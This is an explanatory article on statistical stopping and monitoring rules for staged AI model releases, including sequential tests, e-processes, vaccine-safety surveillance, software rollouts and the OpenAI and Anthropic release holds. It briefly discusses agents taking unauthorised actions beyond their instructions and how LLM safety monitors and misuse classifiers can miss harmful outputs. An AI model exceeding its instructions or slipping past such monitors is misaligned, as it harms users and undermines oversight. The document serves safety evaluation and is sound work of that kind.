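The decision matches the top right cell of the grid, but that doesn't mean OpenAI used a statistical boundary. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed that OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

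The gain and the side effect may have a common cause. An agent that works longer without help has more opportunities to exceed its instructions. Suppose an old agent works alone for one hour per task and a new one for four, and both take an unauthorised action once in every 100 hours. The rate per task is then about four times as high for the new agent. An operator deciding whether to release the agent should set the guardrail per task, because users experience the extra harm even if the hourly rate hasn't changed. The hourly rate can help engineers find out whether the model has become more prone to unauthorised actions or is only doing more work.

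Baronchelli also warned that testing agents individually can't always predict how a group of them will behave, because the size of the group can change the outcome. If a product has many agents working together, the operator would have to run its guardrail tests on whole groups. Each group then counts as roughly one observation, however many agents it contains, so the tests need far more data.

### When the gain is the hazard

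Some capabilities become more dangerous as a model gets better at them. A model that finds more security flaws is more useful both to people defending a computer system and to people attacking it. If a release plan treats cyber skill as an ordinary success metric, it will count the most dangerous result as proof of benefit.

For such a capability, crossing the upper boundary should lead to a hold, and the operator should set that boundary as it would a harm boundary. At the first planned look of the invented release, the O'Brien-Fleming success boundary is a z-score of 4.05, while a hold boundary with a total error rate of 10% and a Pocock-like schedule is only 1.80. If the new model beats the old one by a z-score of 2.5 on a set of hacking tasks, the operator can't yet claim an improvement, but it has more than enough evidence to hold the release.

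The operator needs a fixed threshold as well as a comparison with the old model, because a series of small gains can add up to a dangerous skill. Suppose the operator decides that a model is too dangerous for general release once it can complete 30% of a set of hard hacking tasks. The new model completes 10 of 50, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 34%. The interval includes 30%, so the model may be above or below the threshold. Since the hazard is severe, the operator should hold the release until the whole interval is below the threshold or the safeguards are strong enough for a model above it.

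OpenAI gave a reason of this kind for slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its preparedness framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It released the model in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra does meet the Critical threshold for cyber skill. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

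Crossing the threshold led to stronger safeguards and restricted access, not to permanent withdrawal. OpenAI describes layered safeguards, including trained refusals, misuse classifiers and later detection of abuse. Axios reported that selected organisations got the model first, and that only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber capabilities (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Anthropic had taken a similar course with Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company held the model back in April, partly because it was so good at getting past cyber defences, and released a version in June.

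After a hold like this, the operator has to test the model together with its safeguards. Anthropic's most recent pause concerned that combination. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his explanation that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

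The same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and some news reports treated this delay and the release pause as one decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, separates them. Amodei said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to any incident. The shortfall in the classifiers triggered the release pause, but Amodei gave no miss rate or confidence level when he explained it, so his explanation doesn't show that Anthropic used a statistical stopping rule.

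Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests, and each missed request can do ten times as much damage with the new model as with the old one. To keep the expected damage the same, the operator has to cut the miss rate to 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmful test requests without a single miss, compared with about 300 for a 1% miss rate.

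## Monitoring at every moment instead of at planned looks

The operator of the invented release checks its results after every 2,000 conversations per model. If the new model starts leaking private data just after one look, nobody runs a formal test until the next. A spending function lets the operator add looks, but it still needs a planned end, and some faults are worth monitoring for as long as the model is in use. An anytime-valid test can run after every conversation and needs no planned end, because its false-alarm rate holds however often the operator looks and however long the monitoring lasts.

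### Wald's test, worked by hand

The oldest test of this kind is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for factory quality control. After every observation, the test updates a score that measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of the new model's replies. The operator can accept a harmful-reply rate of 1 in 1,000 or less, but not a rate of 2 in 1,000 or more. The score starts at 1. A harmful reply is twice as probable at the higher rate, so it doubles the score. A harmless reply is slightly less probable at the higher rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.998/0.999. After n replies, k of them harmful:

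score = 2ᵏ × (0.998/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 20 of the first 10,000 replies are harmful, the doublings multiply the score by about 1.05 million and the 9,980 harmless replies divide it by about 22,000, so the score is about 48. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm line is 1/0.05, or 20. The score is above that line, so the operator concludes that the rate is above 1 in 1,000. If only 10 are harmful, the score is about 0.046, which is below 1/20, so the operator concludes that the rate is below 2 in 1,000.

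The reviewers don't need to calculate the score each time. They can count harmful replies and compare the count with two limits:

| Replies reviewed | Harmful replies that raise the alarm | Harmful replies that reject the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 or more | Not yet possible |
| 3,000 | 9 or more | 0 |
| 5,000 | 12 or more | 2 or fewer |
| 10,000 | 19 or more | 10 or fewer |
| 20,000 | 34 or more | 24 or fewer |

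The alarm line works because the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the next reply multiplies the score on average by 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and plans to stop at $20 can't end with more than $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. At true rates below 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is less than 1, so the chance is still at most 1 in 20. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

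The operator can use the same score to test in the other direction. Its reciprocal is the money of a gambler who bets against the higher rate, and that game is fair if the true rate is exactly 2 in 1,000 and unfavourable if it is higher. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000 or higher, the chance that the score ever falls to 1/20 is therefore at most 5%. As in Jones and Tukey's test, only one of the two conclusions can be wrong, so the operator can allow 5% for each without exceeding 5% overall.

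### Between the two rates

The next table gives approximate results for an operator that keeps reviewing until the score reaches one of the two lines.

| True harmful replies per 1,000 | Chance that the alarm comes first | Average replies reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Under 0.1% | 4,600 |
| 1 | 4% | 9,000 |
| 1.5 | 57% | 13,700 |
| 2 | 95% | 7,600 |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 1,300 |

When the true rate is 1.5 per 1,000, the test takes longest and is about equally likely to stop the release or let it grow. Neither result is an error, because the rate is between 1 and 2 per 1,000. An operator that would be unhappy with a rate of 1.5 per 1,000 should make that the higher rate in the test. A model with a true rate of 1 per 1,000 would then need about 29,000 replies on average instead of 9,000.

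A test with a single look would need about 16,000 replies to distinguish a harmful-reply rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 with 5% errors on each side. Wald's test needs about half as many on average if the true rate is either of these, although some runs last much longer. But when no harmful replies appear, Wald's test needs about 3,000 replies to reject a rate of 2 in 1,000, while a test with a single planned look needs about 1,500, by the rule of three.

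### E-processes and confidence sequences

Wald's score is an example of an e-process. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running series of e-values that keeps this property whenever the operator decides to stop, even if the data prompted the decision. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the idea to Ville, Wald and Herbert Robbins, and say that it was a niche topic until around 2017.

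E-values from successive experiments on the same null hypothesis can be multiplied. If one stage of a release ends with an e-value of 5 and the operator then decides to run another stage, which reaches 6, the combined e-value is 30 and crosses the alarm line. Multiplying ordinary p-values would not control the false-alarm rate.

The operator still has to choose the bet. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulate a drug trial in which the new treatment raises the response rate from 30% to 45%. In their simulation, a gambler bets a fixed fraction of the money on each pair of patients. A fraction of 0.31, which suits a difference of that size, gives 72% power, while 0.10 gives 12% and 0.50 gives 59%. All three keep the false alarm rate below the 2.5% target, so a poorly chosen bet reduces the test's power but leaves the test valid.

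An operator that doesn't know how large the harm might be can split the stake, for example by putting half on a rate of 2 in 1,000 and half on 10 in 1,000. It then tracks the average of the two scores, called a mixture. The mixture is still a fair game, but its reciprocal is no longer a valid test of the higher rate, so the operator needs a second score for that test.

A confidence sequence extends the same idea to estimation. The analyst runs an e-process against every possible value of the true difference and keeps the values that no e-process has rejected. The resulting interval moves and narrows as data arrive, and the chance that it ever excludes the true value is at most 5%. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, give the formula that they used at Uber:

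half-width = √{[V(V + τ)/τ] × [2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + τ)/V)]}

V is the variance of the estimated difference, and τ sets how widely the bets are spread. For the invented release, setting τ to the square of the hoped-for 2.5 points gives an interval of ±4.9 points after 2,000 conversations per model and ±2.4 after 8,000. Ordinary 95% intervals, which are valid for one look, would be ±3.0 and ±1.5.

### Vaccine safety

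Wald's test needs one fixed alternative. As *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains, a team watching for side effects would have to name a relative risk in advance, such as twice the normal rate. If the true risk is only 1.3 times normal, the data may count as evidence of safety in a test set up for a doubling.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues addressed this in 2011 with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each look, the analyst finds the relative risk that best fits the data and calculates the score for that risk. If a team expects 10 seizures after vaccination and observes 15, the best-fitting risk is 1.5 times normal. Its score is about 3, compared with about 1.5 for a doubled risk.

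Choosing the best bet after seeing the outcome makes the game unfair, so the threshold of 20 doesn't apply. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes how to correct for this by using the number of looks and the data expected at each to calculate a critical value before surveillance starts. MaxSPRT can therefore run weekly, but like a spending function, it needs a planned end. It also tests only for harm. When the observed risk is below normal, the analyst sets the logarithm of the score to zero, so the test can never show that a vaccine is safe.

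The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health organisations, has used such rapid monitoring since 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* uses MaxSPRT each month to compare illness after vaccination with background rates from earlier data.

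Such comparisons can give the wrong sign for reasons other than chance. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run of the Datalink's method on older whooping-cough vaccines. Earlier studies had led the team to expect fewer seizures with the newer, acellular vaccine, but the data showed fewer with the old one. The team then found that recorded seizure rates had changed strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. An anytime-valid test would have had the same problem. An AI operator can avoid it by splitting users randomly between the old and new models instead of comparing this month's complaints with last year's.

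### Software rollouts at Uber and Netflix

Uber's 2019 system is an early example of a staged rollout with a running test. A new app feature went to 1% of users, then typically 5%, 20% and 50%, with a control group of equal size at each stage. Every hour, the system ran a mixture version of Wald's test on measures such as successful logins and crashes. An alarm paused or reversed the rollout.

Zhao and colleagues found that the basic test gave too many false alarms because the same people used the app repeatedly, and a person's sessions resemble each other. They corrected this by dividing users into ten groups, recalculating the average with each group left out in turn, and estimating the variance from how much the average varied.

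The researchers compared three ways to choose the size of the next stage: a fixed timetable, the sample needed to detect a chosen difference, and a limit on the risk of harming too many users. To apply the risk limit, the system estimated the probability that total losses would exceed a set amount and kept it near 10%. On data from one real rollout, with 200 random splits for each method, false alarms occurred in 1% to 1.5% of comparisons between identical versions. When the researchers added an artificial change averaging 5%, the system detected it at least 97% of the time. Detection took an average of 58 hours with the slower timetable and 44 hours with the risk limit. Losses exceeded the set amount in 12% of runs with the risk limit and 22% with the faster timetable.

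The system released a feature to everyone only when it had 90% power to detect a 5% change and no alarm had sounded. A feature that was truly 5% worse would be released about one time in ten, so this rule partly serves as a non-inferiority test, but with a higher error rate than the usual 2.5%.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a faster version at Netflix. The company's developers had been given tests designed for a single use but ran them repeatedly to catch faults early. The new test compares whole distributions instead of averages, because a few very long waits can matter more than a small delay for everyone. It took about 65 seconds to flag a rise in video start times and about 11 seconds to flag a bug that stopped some videos from playing. The old method would have taken half an hour or more.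 Both examples are successes selected for the paper, and Netflix has enormous traffic, so an operator watching for rare harmful replies shouldn't expect similar speed.

If nothing is wrong, an open-ended test will usually run forever. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stopping rule, based on the same confidence sequence that detects harm. The test also ends when that sequence excludes any difference larger than a tolerance the developer has set.

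### Auditing and monitoring AI systems

Auditors of AI systems often choose each test case after seeing the previous answers, which breaks the assumptions of most statistical tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows this and still limits false alarms. The auditor keeps two scores, each similar to the one for harmful replies. One tests the claim that the system meets a target accuracy on every sizeable group of inputs. The other tests the claim that the auditor's search will find a group on which the system misses that target. At most one claim can be true, so at most one test can give a false alarm, and the auditor needs no correction for running both.

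The second claim is harder to test, because the auditor might find the fault on the next attempt. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this claim can do better than chance until the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance. For the first claim, they also divide the stake among many possible starting points, since an auditor may take time to find a weak spot.

The researchers planted faults in a simulated AI system. An auditor given the fault's location in advance could prove the fault with 15 to 25 cases. An auditor that learned during the audit needed more cases but did much better than one with a fixed sampling plan. The researchers also audited a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system's agreement with human reviewers was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the learning auditor concentrated on the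 weak categories.

The fixed plans often passed faulty systems. Zhou and colleagues point out that these results are mathematically correct, since the systems did pass those particular audits, but that people may mistake them for proof of robustness. A score below 1/20 in the harmful-reply example has the same limitation if the reviewed replies came from an easy sample.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller unit, a single answer or conversation as the model produces it. A second model rates the safety of the text so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the rating falls below a threshold. The researchers use labelled examples to set the threshold so that the monitor interrupts no more than a chosen share of safe conversations. They compare this monitor with others that turn the ratings into an e-process.

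The simple threshold was competitive with the e-process monitors. On mathematical problems, it caught fewer wrong answers but flagged them earlier, about halfway through. One e-process monitor also exceeded its allowed false-alarm rate at the 5% and 10% settings for one of the two models tested. That monitor had to estimate from data how ratings behave in safe and unsafe cases, and an e-process guarantee depends on the accuracy of such estimates.

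The quality of the ratings mattered more than the choice of statistics. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, using a rater trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another, using a general-purpose rater. The simple threshold needs labelled examples that resemble the conversations it will monitor. Based on this study, an operator who has such examples has little reason to use an e-process inside each conversation. The operator would still need a running score to tell whether harmful conversations are becoming too common across the release.

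### The cost under a deadline

Perini and colleagues, the Meta researchers behind the A/B-testing design with a futility boundary, argue that open-ended tests suit product teams badly. When a team has a deadline, an open-ended test reserves part of its false-alarm allowance for looks after the deadline that the team will never take. The researchers leave the comparison with such tests to a later paper, so their results don't show how large the waste is.

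Three other studies found lower power for methods that allow monitoring at every moment. With 20 planned looks, Sokolova and Sokolov found 72% power for the e-process and 86% for an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary. With five looks, they found 69% and 87%. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) also found the highest power for planned looks. In an example from Holmes and Walker's *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), an e-process had 44% power and an ordinary single test had 90%. The size of the loss evidently depends on the bet and the sample size.

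Sokolova and Sokolov report the opposite result for testing after every pair of patients, where the e-process reached 75% power and the O'Brien-Fleming boundary only 10%. This looks like a fault in the simulation. The boundary's false-alarm rate was 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%. After two or three patients, the estimated standard error can be close to zero, which makes z-scores enormous, and the researchers probably had to raise the whole boundary to allow for them. In large samples, a boundary of 2.2414/√t keeps the false-alarm rate at 2.5% even if the operator looks continuously until the planned end. The O'Brien-Fleming-like spending function uses the same constant for this reason. In theory, this boundary would have about 86% power in their trial.

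In the invented release, an operator could watch the solve rate continuously and declare success as soon as the new model is about 139 requests ahead, compared with 125 for four looks. This rule would have about 88% power to detect a 2.5-point gain within 8,000 conversations per model, against 90% for a single look. The confidence sequence from Uber's formula would have about 70%. Here too, frequent looking reduces power only slightly, and most of the confidence sequence's loss comes from allowing the test to continue indefinitely.

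Defenders of anytime-valid tests reply that real teams don't keep to their plans. Netflix's developers didn't, and Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. A spending function allows irregular looks, but the test is no longer valid if a team reaches its planned end with a z-score of 1.9 and decides to run another week. An e-process remains valid in that case, and the loss of power may be acceptable if the team would otherwise have no valid test.

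Holmes and Walker offer a compromise for teams that can keep to a maximum sample size. At any moment, the team can calculate conditional power under the null hypothesis, which is the probability that the planned final test will succeed assuming the new treatment has no effect in the data still to come. If that probability is high enough, the team can stop. In the example where the e-process had 44% power, this method had 91%, with a maximum sample about 2% larger than the ordinary test's. In a retrospective analysis of a stroke trial with 19,397 patients, the method would have stopped the trial after 7 of the 15 months analysed.

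In a staged deployment, benefit and harm can call for different monitoring schedules. A test for benefit has a deadline because the operator wants to decide about the release, so planned looks or a continuous boundary with a fixed end usually suit it better than a boundary with no fixed end. Monitoring for harm has no such deadline and can continue for months after the release. There is no control group once everyone has the new model, but the operator can still compare the rate of harmful replies with a fixed rate.

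### Futility without a final look

With planned looks, futility means that the final test will probably fail. An open-ended test has no final look, so the operator has to check whether the data already rule out a worthwhile improvement.

Sokolova and Sokolov suggest two ways to stop for futility. The operator can stop when the upper end of the confidence sequence falls below the smallest worthwhile gain, or it can run a reversed e-process, which measures the evidence against a gain of at least that size. They simulated trials with up to 300 patients per group, a true gain of 3 percentage points and a smallest worthwhile gain of 10. The confidence sequence led to a futility stop in 14% of trials and the reversed e-process in 54%. Part of the gap comes from the error allowances, which were 5% for the confidence sequence and 10% for the reversed e-process.

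Stopping based on a forecast works about as well in the same trial. Suppose the committee looks once, halfway through, and stops if the predictive probability of success, calculated with a flat prior, is below 10%. It would stop about 47% of trials with a 3-point gain and mistakenly stop about 9% of those with a 10-point gain. The reversed e-process limits the probability of that mistake to 10%, however often the committee looks.

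A team that stops on a reversed e-process can conclude that the gain is smaller than 10 points, which it couldn't conclude from a forecast alone. This may help the team decide whether to try the same idea again.

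## Where staged AI releases break the assumptions

A stopping boundary has its stated error rates only if the assumptions used to calculate it hold. The usual assumptions are that later users resemble earlier ones, observations are independent, outcomes arrive promptly and the new model affects everyone in roughly the same way. It must also be true that nobody alters the model during the test or tries to manipulate its result. Staged releases violate all of these assumptions to some degree, and testing continuously instead of at planned looks doesn't fix this.

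### Early users differ from later ones

The first stage of a release often goes to staff, volunteers or vetted customers. Suppose a new assistant model works as well as the old one for staff, who write clear requests, but fails more often for people who write in fragments. A randomised comparison among staff would be accurate for staff but would miss this harm, however many staff conversations the operator collects. Zhao and colleagues, who built Uber's rollout system, warn of the same risk when a company tests a feature in a couple of cities before releasing it in all of them.

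When the early stages aren't a random sample of eventual users, the test usually misses harm, though demanding testers can also cause a false alarm. Operators can fix this by drawing each stage at random from everyone who will eventually get the model, even if the stage is only 1% of them. An operator that has to start with volunteers can still stop the release because of their results, but it should start collecting evidence of safety only at the first random stage.

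In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) show that a clean record before release may not distinguish a safe deployment from a harmful one. They built 272 pairs of simulated deployments of AI agents. In each pair, one deployment was safe and the other harmful, but all the evidence available before release was identical. A rule that sees only this evidence must treat both alike. If it declines to decide 20% of the time, it will make the wrong decision at least 40% of the time in one of the two deployments. They made the pairs indistinguishable on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often real audits are this uninformative.

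### Adding up stages can reverse the sign

Pooling results across stages may give an unfair comparison even when the comparison within each stage is fair. Suppose an operator sends 10% of conversations to the new model in the first week and 50% in the second, and people happen to bring harder requests in the first week. A larger share of the new model's conversations then comes from the easier week, so the pooled comparison is biased in its favor.

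| | New model solved | Old model solved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 4,500 of 9,000 (50%) | −2 points |
| Week 2 | 3,400 of 5,000 (68%) | 3,500 of 5,000 (70%) | −2 points |
| Both weeks added together | 3,880 of 6,000 (64.7%) | 8,000 of 14,000 (57.1%) | +7.5 points |

The new model does worse than the old one in both weeks, but it is 7.5 points ahead when the weeks are combined, with a z-score of about 9.9. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because five sixths of the new model's conversations came from the easy week, compared with about a third of the old model's.

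If the easy week had come first, the totals could have made a better model look harmful. Microsoft (2009) gives a similar example in slides on its web experiments. A new page gets 1% of visitors on Friday and 50% on Saturday. A larger share of visitors act on the new page than on the old one each day (2.30% against 2.02%, then 1.20% against 1.00%), but a smaller share do over the two days combined (1.22% against 1.68%). Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) say in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* that they discovered the problem once they could gradually increase a new version's share of traffic.

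Software that adjusts the traffic split automatically can make the problem worse. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketing test in which an algorithm gave more traffic to whichever message had the better running average. After day 8 it sent most of the traffic to message A, although message B did better on most days.

The operator can avoid the reversal by calculating the difference within each stage and then averaging the differences, weighted by information. In the example, this gives −2 points and a z-score of about −2.5. Uber instead kept the two groups equal in size at every stage and left everyone else out of the analysis. This makes the totals safe to add but discards data. In the first week of the example, equal groups of 1,000 would supply 500 units of information instead of 900.

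Neither method helps if the effect depends on how many people have the new version. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a LinkedIn test whose estimated effect shrank as the company released the treatment more widely. This can happen when users compete. For example, an assistant that writes better job applications helps an applicant less once rivals have it too. Li (2025) warns in *Learning Across Experiments and Time* that mixing early and late outcomes biases the estimate when the effect changes over time. The operator should therefore compare the estimates from successive stages and, if they drift, rely on the latest.

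### The same users come back

A person who struggles with an assistant on Monday will probably struggle on Tuesday too, so a second day of data from the same people tells the operator less than a day of data from new people. Perini and colleagues, the Meta researchers, correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective number of days = t² / (sum of all R_ij)

t is the number of days, and R_ij is the correlation between the results of day i and day j. The sum includes each day's correlation with itself, which is 1, and counts every pair of different days twice. If the days are independent, the sum and the effective number of days both equal t.

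Suppose a test runs for seven days and the results from any two days have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the seven-day total is 7 + 42 × 0.3 = 19.6 times the variance of one day, so the effective number of independent days is 49 / 19.6 = 2.5. The true standard error is √(7 / 2.5) = 1.67 times what the operator would calculate by treating the days as independent. A calculated z-score of 1.96 is really 1.17, and the false-alarm rate on each side is about 12% instead of 2.5%.

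The extra errors are false alarms in a test for harm and missed harms in a non-inferiority test, where a model that is worse by exactly the margin also passes about 12% of the time. Running the test for longer hardly helps. With a constant correlation of 0.3 between days, 14 days provide as much information as 2.9 independent days, and no number of days provides more than 3.3 independent days' worth. The operator needs more users instead, and must also recalculate the information fraction, which is 88% after 7 of 14 days rather than 50%.

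Perini and colleagues estimate the correlations from past tests that compared two identical versions. Uber's method, which leaves out one group of users at a time, doesn't need past tests. Zhao and colleagues found that two other standard corrections controlled false alarms equally well, but those methods require the company to store every event, while Uber's needs only totals for each group. *YEAST* (2024) presents a test for continuous monitoring that allows some dependence between a user's repeated visits, provided the operator sets the test's length in advance.

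The size of this correction depends on what the operator randomises. The invented release randomises conversations, so the same person uses both models and the ordinary standard error is roughly right. But many companies randomise whole users, and Microsoft's slides recommend showing each user the same version on every visit. Randomising by conversation also means that a bad experience with one model can change how someone uses the other.

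### Some harms surface weeks later

A security flaw in AI-written code may do no visible damage until somebody finds it, and people may take months to become dependent on an assistant. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between making a decision and learning its outcome the blind period. It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and can last years in medicine.

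Interim looks during the blind period can miss harm. Suppose two equal groups use the old and new models, and one week's conversations will eventually bring 60 serious complaints about the new model and 30 about the old one. Half of the outstanding complaints arrive every two weeks. By the end of the week only about 15% have arrived, roughly 9 against 5. The z-score averages about −1.2 at that point, but it will be −3.2 once every complaint is in. If the operator holds the release at its current size for two more weeks, 58% of that week's complaints will have arrived and their z-score will average −2.4.

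Waiting is the most reliable fix. The operator should also keep some users on the old model as a control group for as long as harm might still appear.

An operator that can't wait for the harm to appear can use a proxy outcome, which it can measure at once and expects to predict the harm. For coding, this might be the number of flaws that an automatic scanner finds. But the proxy may fail to predict the harm. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, which were the proxy, but increased deaths. The good user ratings before the GPT-4o rollback were also a poor proxy.

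Solozobov tested proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial changes to the data. The proxies detected every change that altered the transactions, but none that altered only the transactions' relationship to fraud. No proxy based only on the inputs can do better in that second case. Proxies also raise false alarms over harmless changes. The study covered fraud, but a scanner could similarly miss a new kind of flaw in an assistant's code if the code looks as clean as before.

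A sensible rule is to stop expanding a release when a proxy result is bad, but never to treat a good result as proof that there is no delayed harm.

### The average can hide a harmed group

Suppose the new model's rate of solved requests is 4 percentage points higher in English and 10 points lower in other languages, which make up a tenth of conversations. The overall rate rises by 2.6 points. After 8,000 conversations per model, the z-score averages about 3.4, and the operator will probably declare success. The 800 conversations per model in other languages, tested separately, would have a z-score of about −4.1.

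In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured how often a standard test misses harm confined to a minority. They simulated trials with 2,000 participants and an O'Brien-Fleming boundary for harm at the halfway point. When the treatment harmed 10% of participants by one standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, the test stopped fewer than 20% of trials. Averaging over all participants shrinks the effect to a tenth of its size. Testing only the harmed group would use a tenth of the data, but the z-score would be about three times as high on average.

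The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which group to test. The researchers' method, CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously), works it out from the data in two steps at each look:

1. A machine-learning model estimates how much the treatment harms each participant, given characteristics such as age, region or device. CLASH then turns this estimate into a weight between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that the harm exceeds a small threshold δ.
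2. An ordinary stopping test for harm runs on the weighted data, so participants who are probably unharmed count for little.

If h is a participant's estimated harm, s its standard error and δ the harm threshold, the participant's weight is 1 − Φ((δ − h) / s). With a threshold of 1 point and a standard error of 2 points, a participant with an estimated harm of 3 points gets a weight of 0.84, and one with an estimated benefit of 2 points gets 0.07. The model must estimate each participant's harm without using that participant's own outcome. Otherwise people who did badly by chance would get high weights, and CLASH would detect harm where there was none.

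In simulations with 4,000 participants and a harmed minority of 12.5%, CLASH stopped harmful trials much more often than the standard tests did, without stopping harmless ones more often. Another evaluation used data from a technology company's trial of a software update on 500,000 users in eight regions. The update clearly worsened the experience in one region, slightly worsened it in three and improved it in two. If the data had been checked after every 20,000 users, CLASH would have stopped the trial at 40,000 users and the standard method at 60,000. A statistical test of the worst region alone would also have stopped it at 40,000.

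The gain is useful but modest, because the standard test also detected the harm in this case. CLASH's guarantee against false alarms holds only for large samples, and the method performs poorly with 200 participants or with 500 recorded characteristics. It also can't identify a harmed group that the recorded characteristics don't distinguish. If an operator doesn't record the language of a conversation, for example, CLASH may miss a harm confined to conversations in one language.

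*GAAVI* (Cho, Dwivedi and Kallus, 2026) describes a later method that can run continuously after a minimum sample. It tests whether the treatment affects any group, without fixing the groups beforehand. Separate tests on preset groups can fail completely when a group mixes people with opposite effects, although they did best in one simulation where the groups happened to match the pattern of effects. GAAVI can raise an alarm because some group benefits, so an operator can't use it alone as a harm boundary.

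When the operator knows which groups matter, it can test each one separately and correct for the number of tests. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which applies running tests to reports of harm, finds that this correction delays stopping only modestly. For a test like Wald's, correcting for ten groups raises the alarm line from 20 to 200 and makes the wait about 1.8 times as long. With a hundred groups, the wait is about 2.5 times as long as with one.

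Rare groups are a bigger problem because their outcomes accumulate slowly. Behera and Payal's monitor approves a release only when the upper confidence limit for harm is acceptable in every group on a preset list, and otherwise may return "cannot determine". With ten groups and a 5% error rate, their formula gives limits of about ±10 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes from a group and ±3.5 after 10,000. If a group makes up 2% of users, collecting 10,000 outcomes from it takes half a million conversations across all users. In their simulations, the monitor became reliable within 20,000 observations in only 4 of 18 settings.

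The PACK committee removed one harmed group from its trial, and a design can plan for such removals in advance. The clinical design in *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) tests each subgroup at every look and can stop enrolling one while the others continue. But *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cautions that subgroup analyses in trials designed to measure an overall effect have low power and are prone to results that later studies fail to repeat.

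### The model changes during the release

Operators rewrite system prompts, adjust filters and retrain models while a release is under way. If they keep adding results to the same count after these changes, they are testing a mixture of versions rather than the version users will get.

A test that counts every conversation since the release began can hide harm that starts later. Suppose the new model matches the old one for 6,000 conversations per model, and then a new filter lowers its solve rate by 6 percentage points. After another 2,000 conversations per model, the z-score averages −3.9 if the operator counts only those conversations, but −1.9 if it counts all 8,000. Counting every conversation can also cause false alarms after developers fix a fault, because the old failures stay in the total.

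The count has to restart whenever a change could alter the difference between the two models. Such changes include new weights, prompts, tools or filters on either side. Adding a filter to both models also requires a restart, since it may block more of one model's answers than the other's. Changing the share of traffic doesn't require one if the operator compares the models within each stage. After a restart, the release should go back to a stage with little traffic, because the earlier evidence of safety comes from a different version.

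An operator that can restart a test is tempted to keep changing the model until it passes. If it tests five useless versions in turn, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%. Cutting each version's chance to 0.5% keeps the overall chance to at most 2.5%, but only if the operator knows in advance that it will test no more than five.

*Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for experiments that add and drop versions without a fixed plan. Each version gets its own running test, based on the same betting idea as an e-process. Whenever a version enters or leaves, the operator randomises users afresh among the current versions, always including the old version. An unchanged version keeps its earlier evidence, because each comparison uses only people who were in the experiment at the same time. The operator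 can use past results, but not future information, to decide which versions to add or drop. The design limits the expected share of false findings among the versions it declares effective, rather than the chance of making any false finding.

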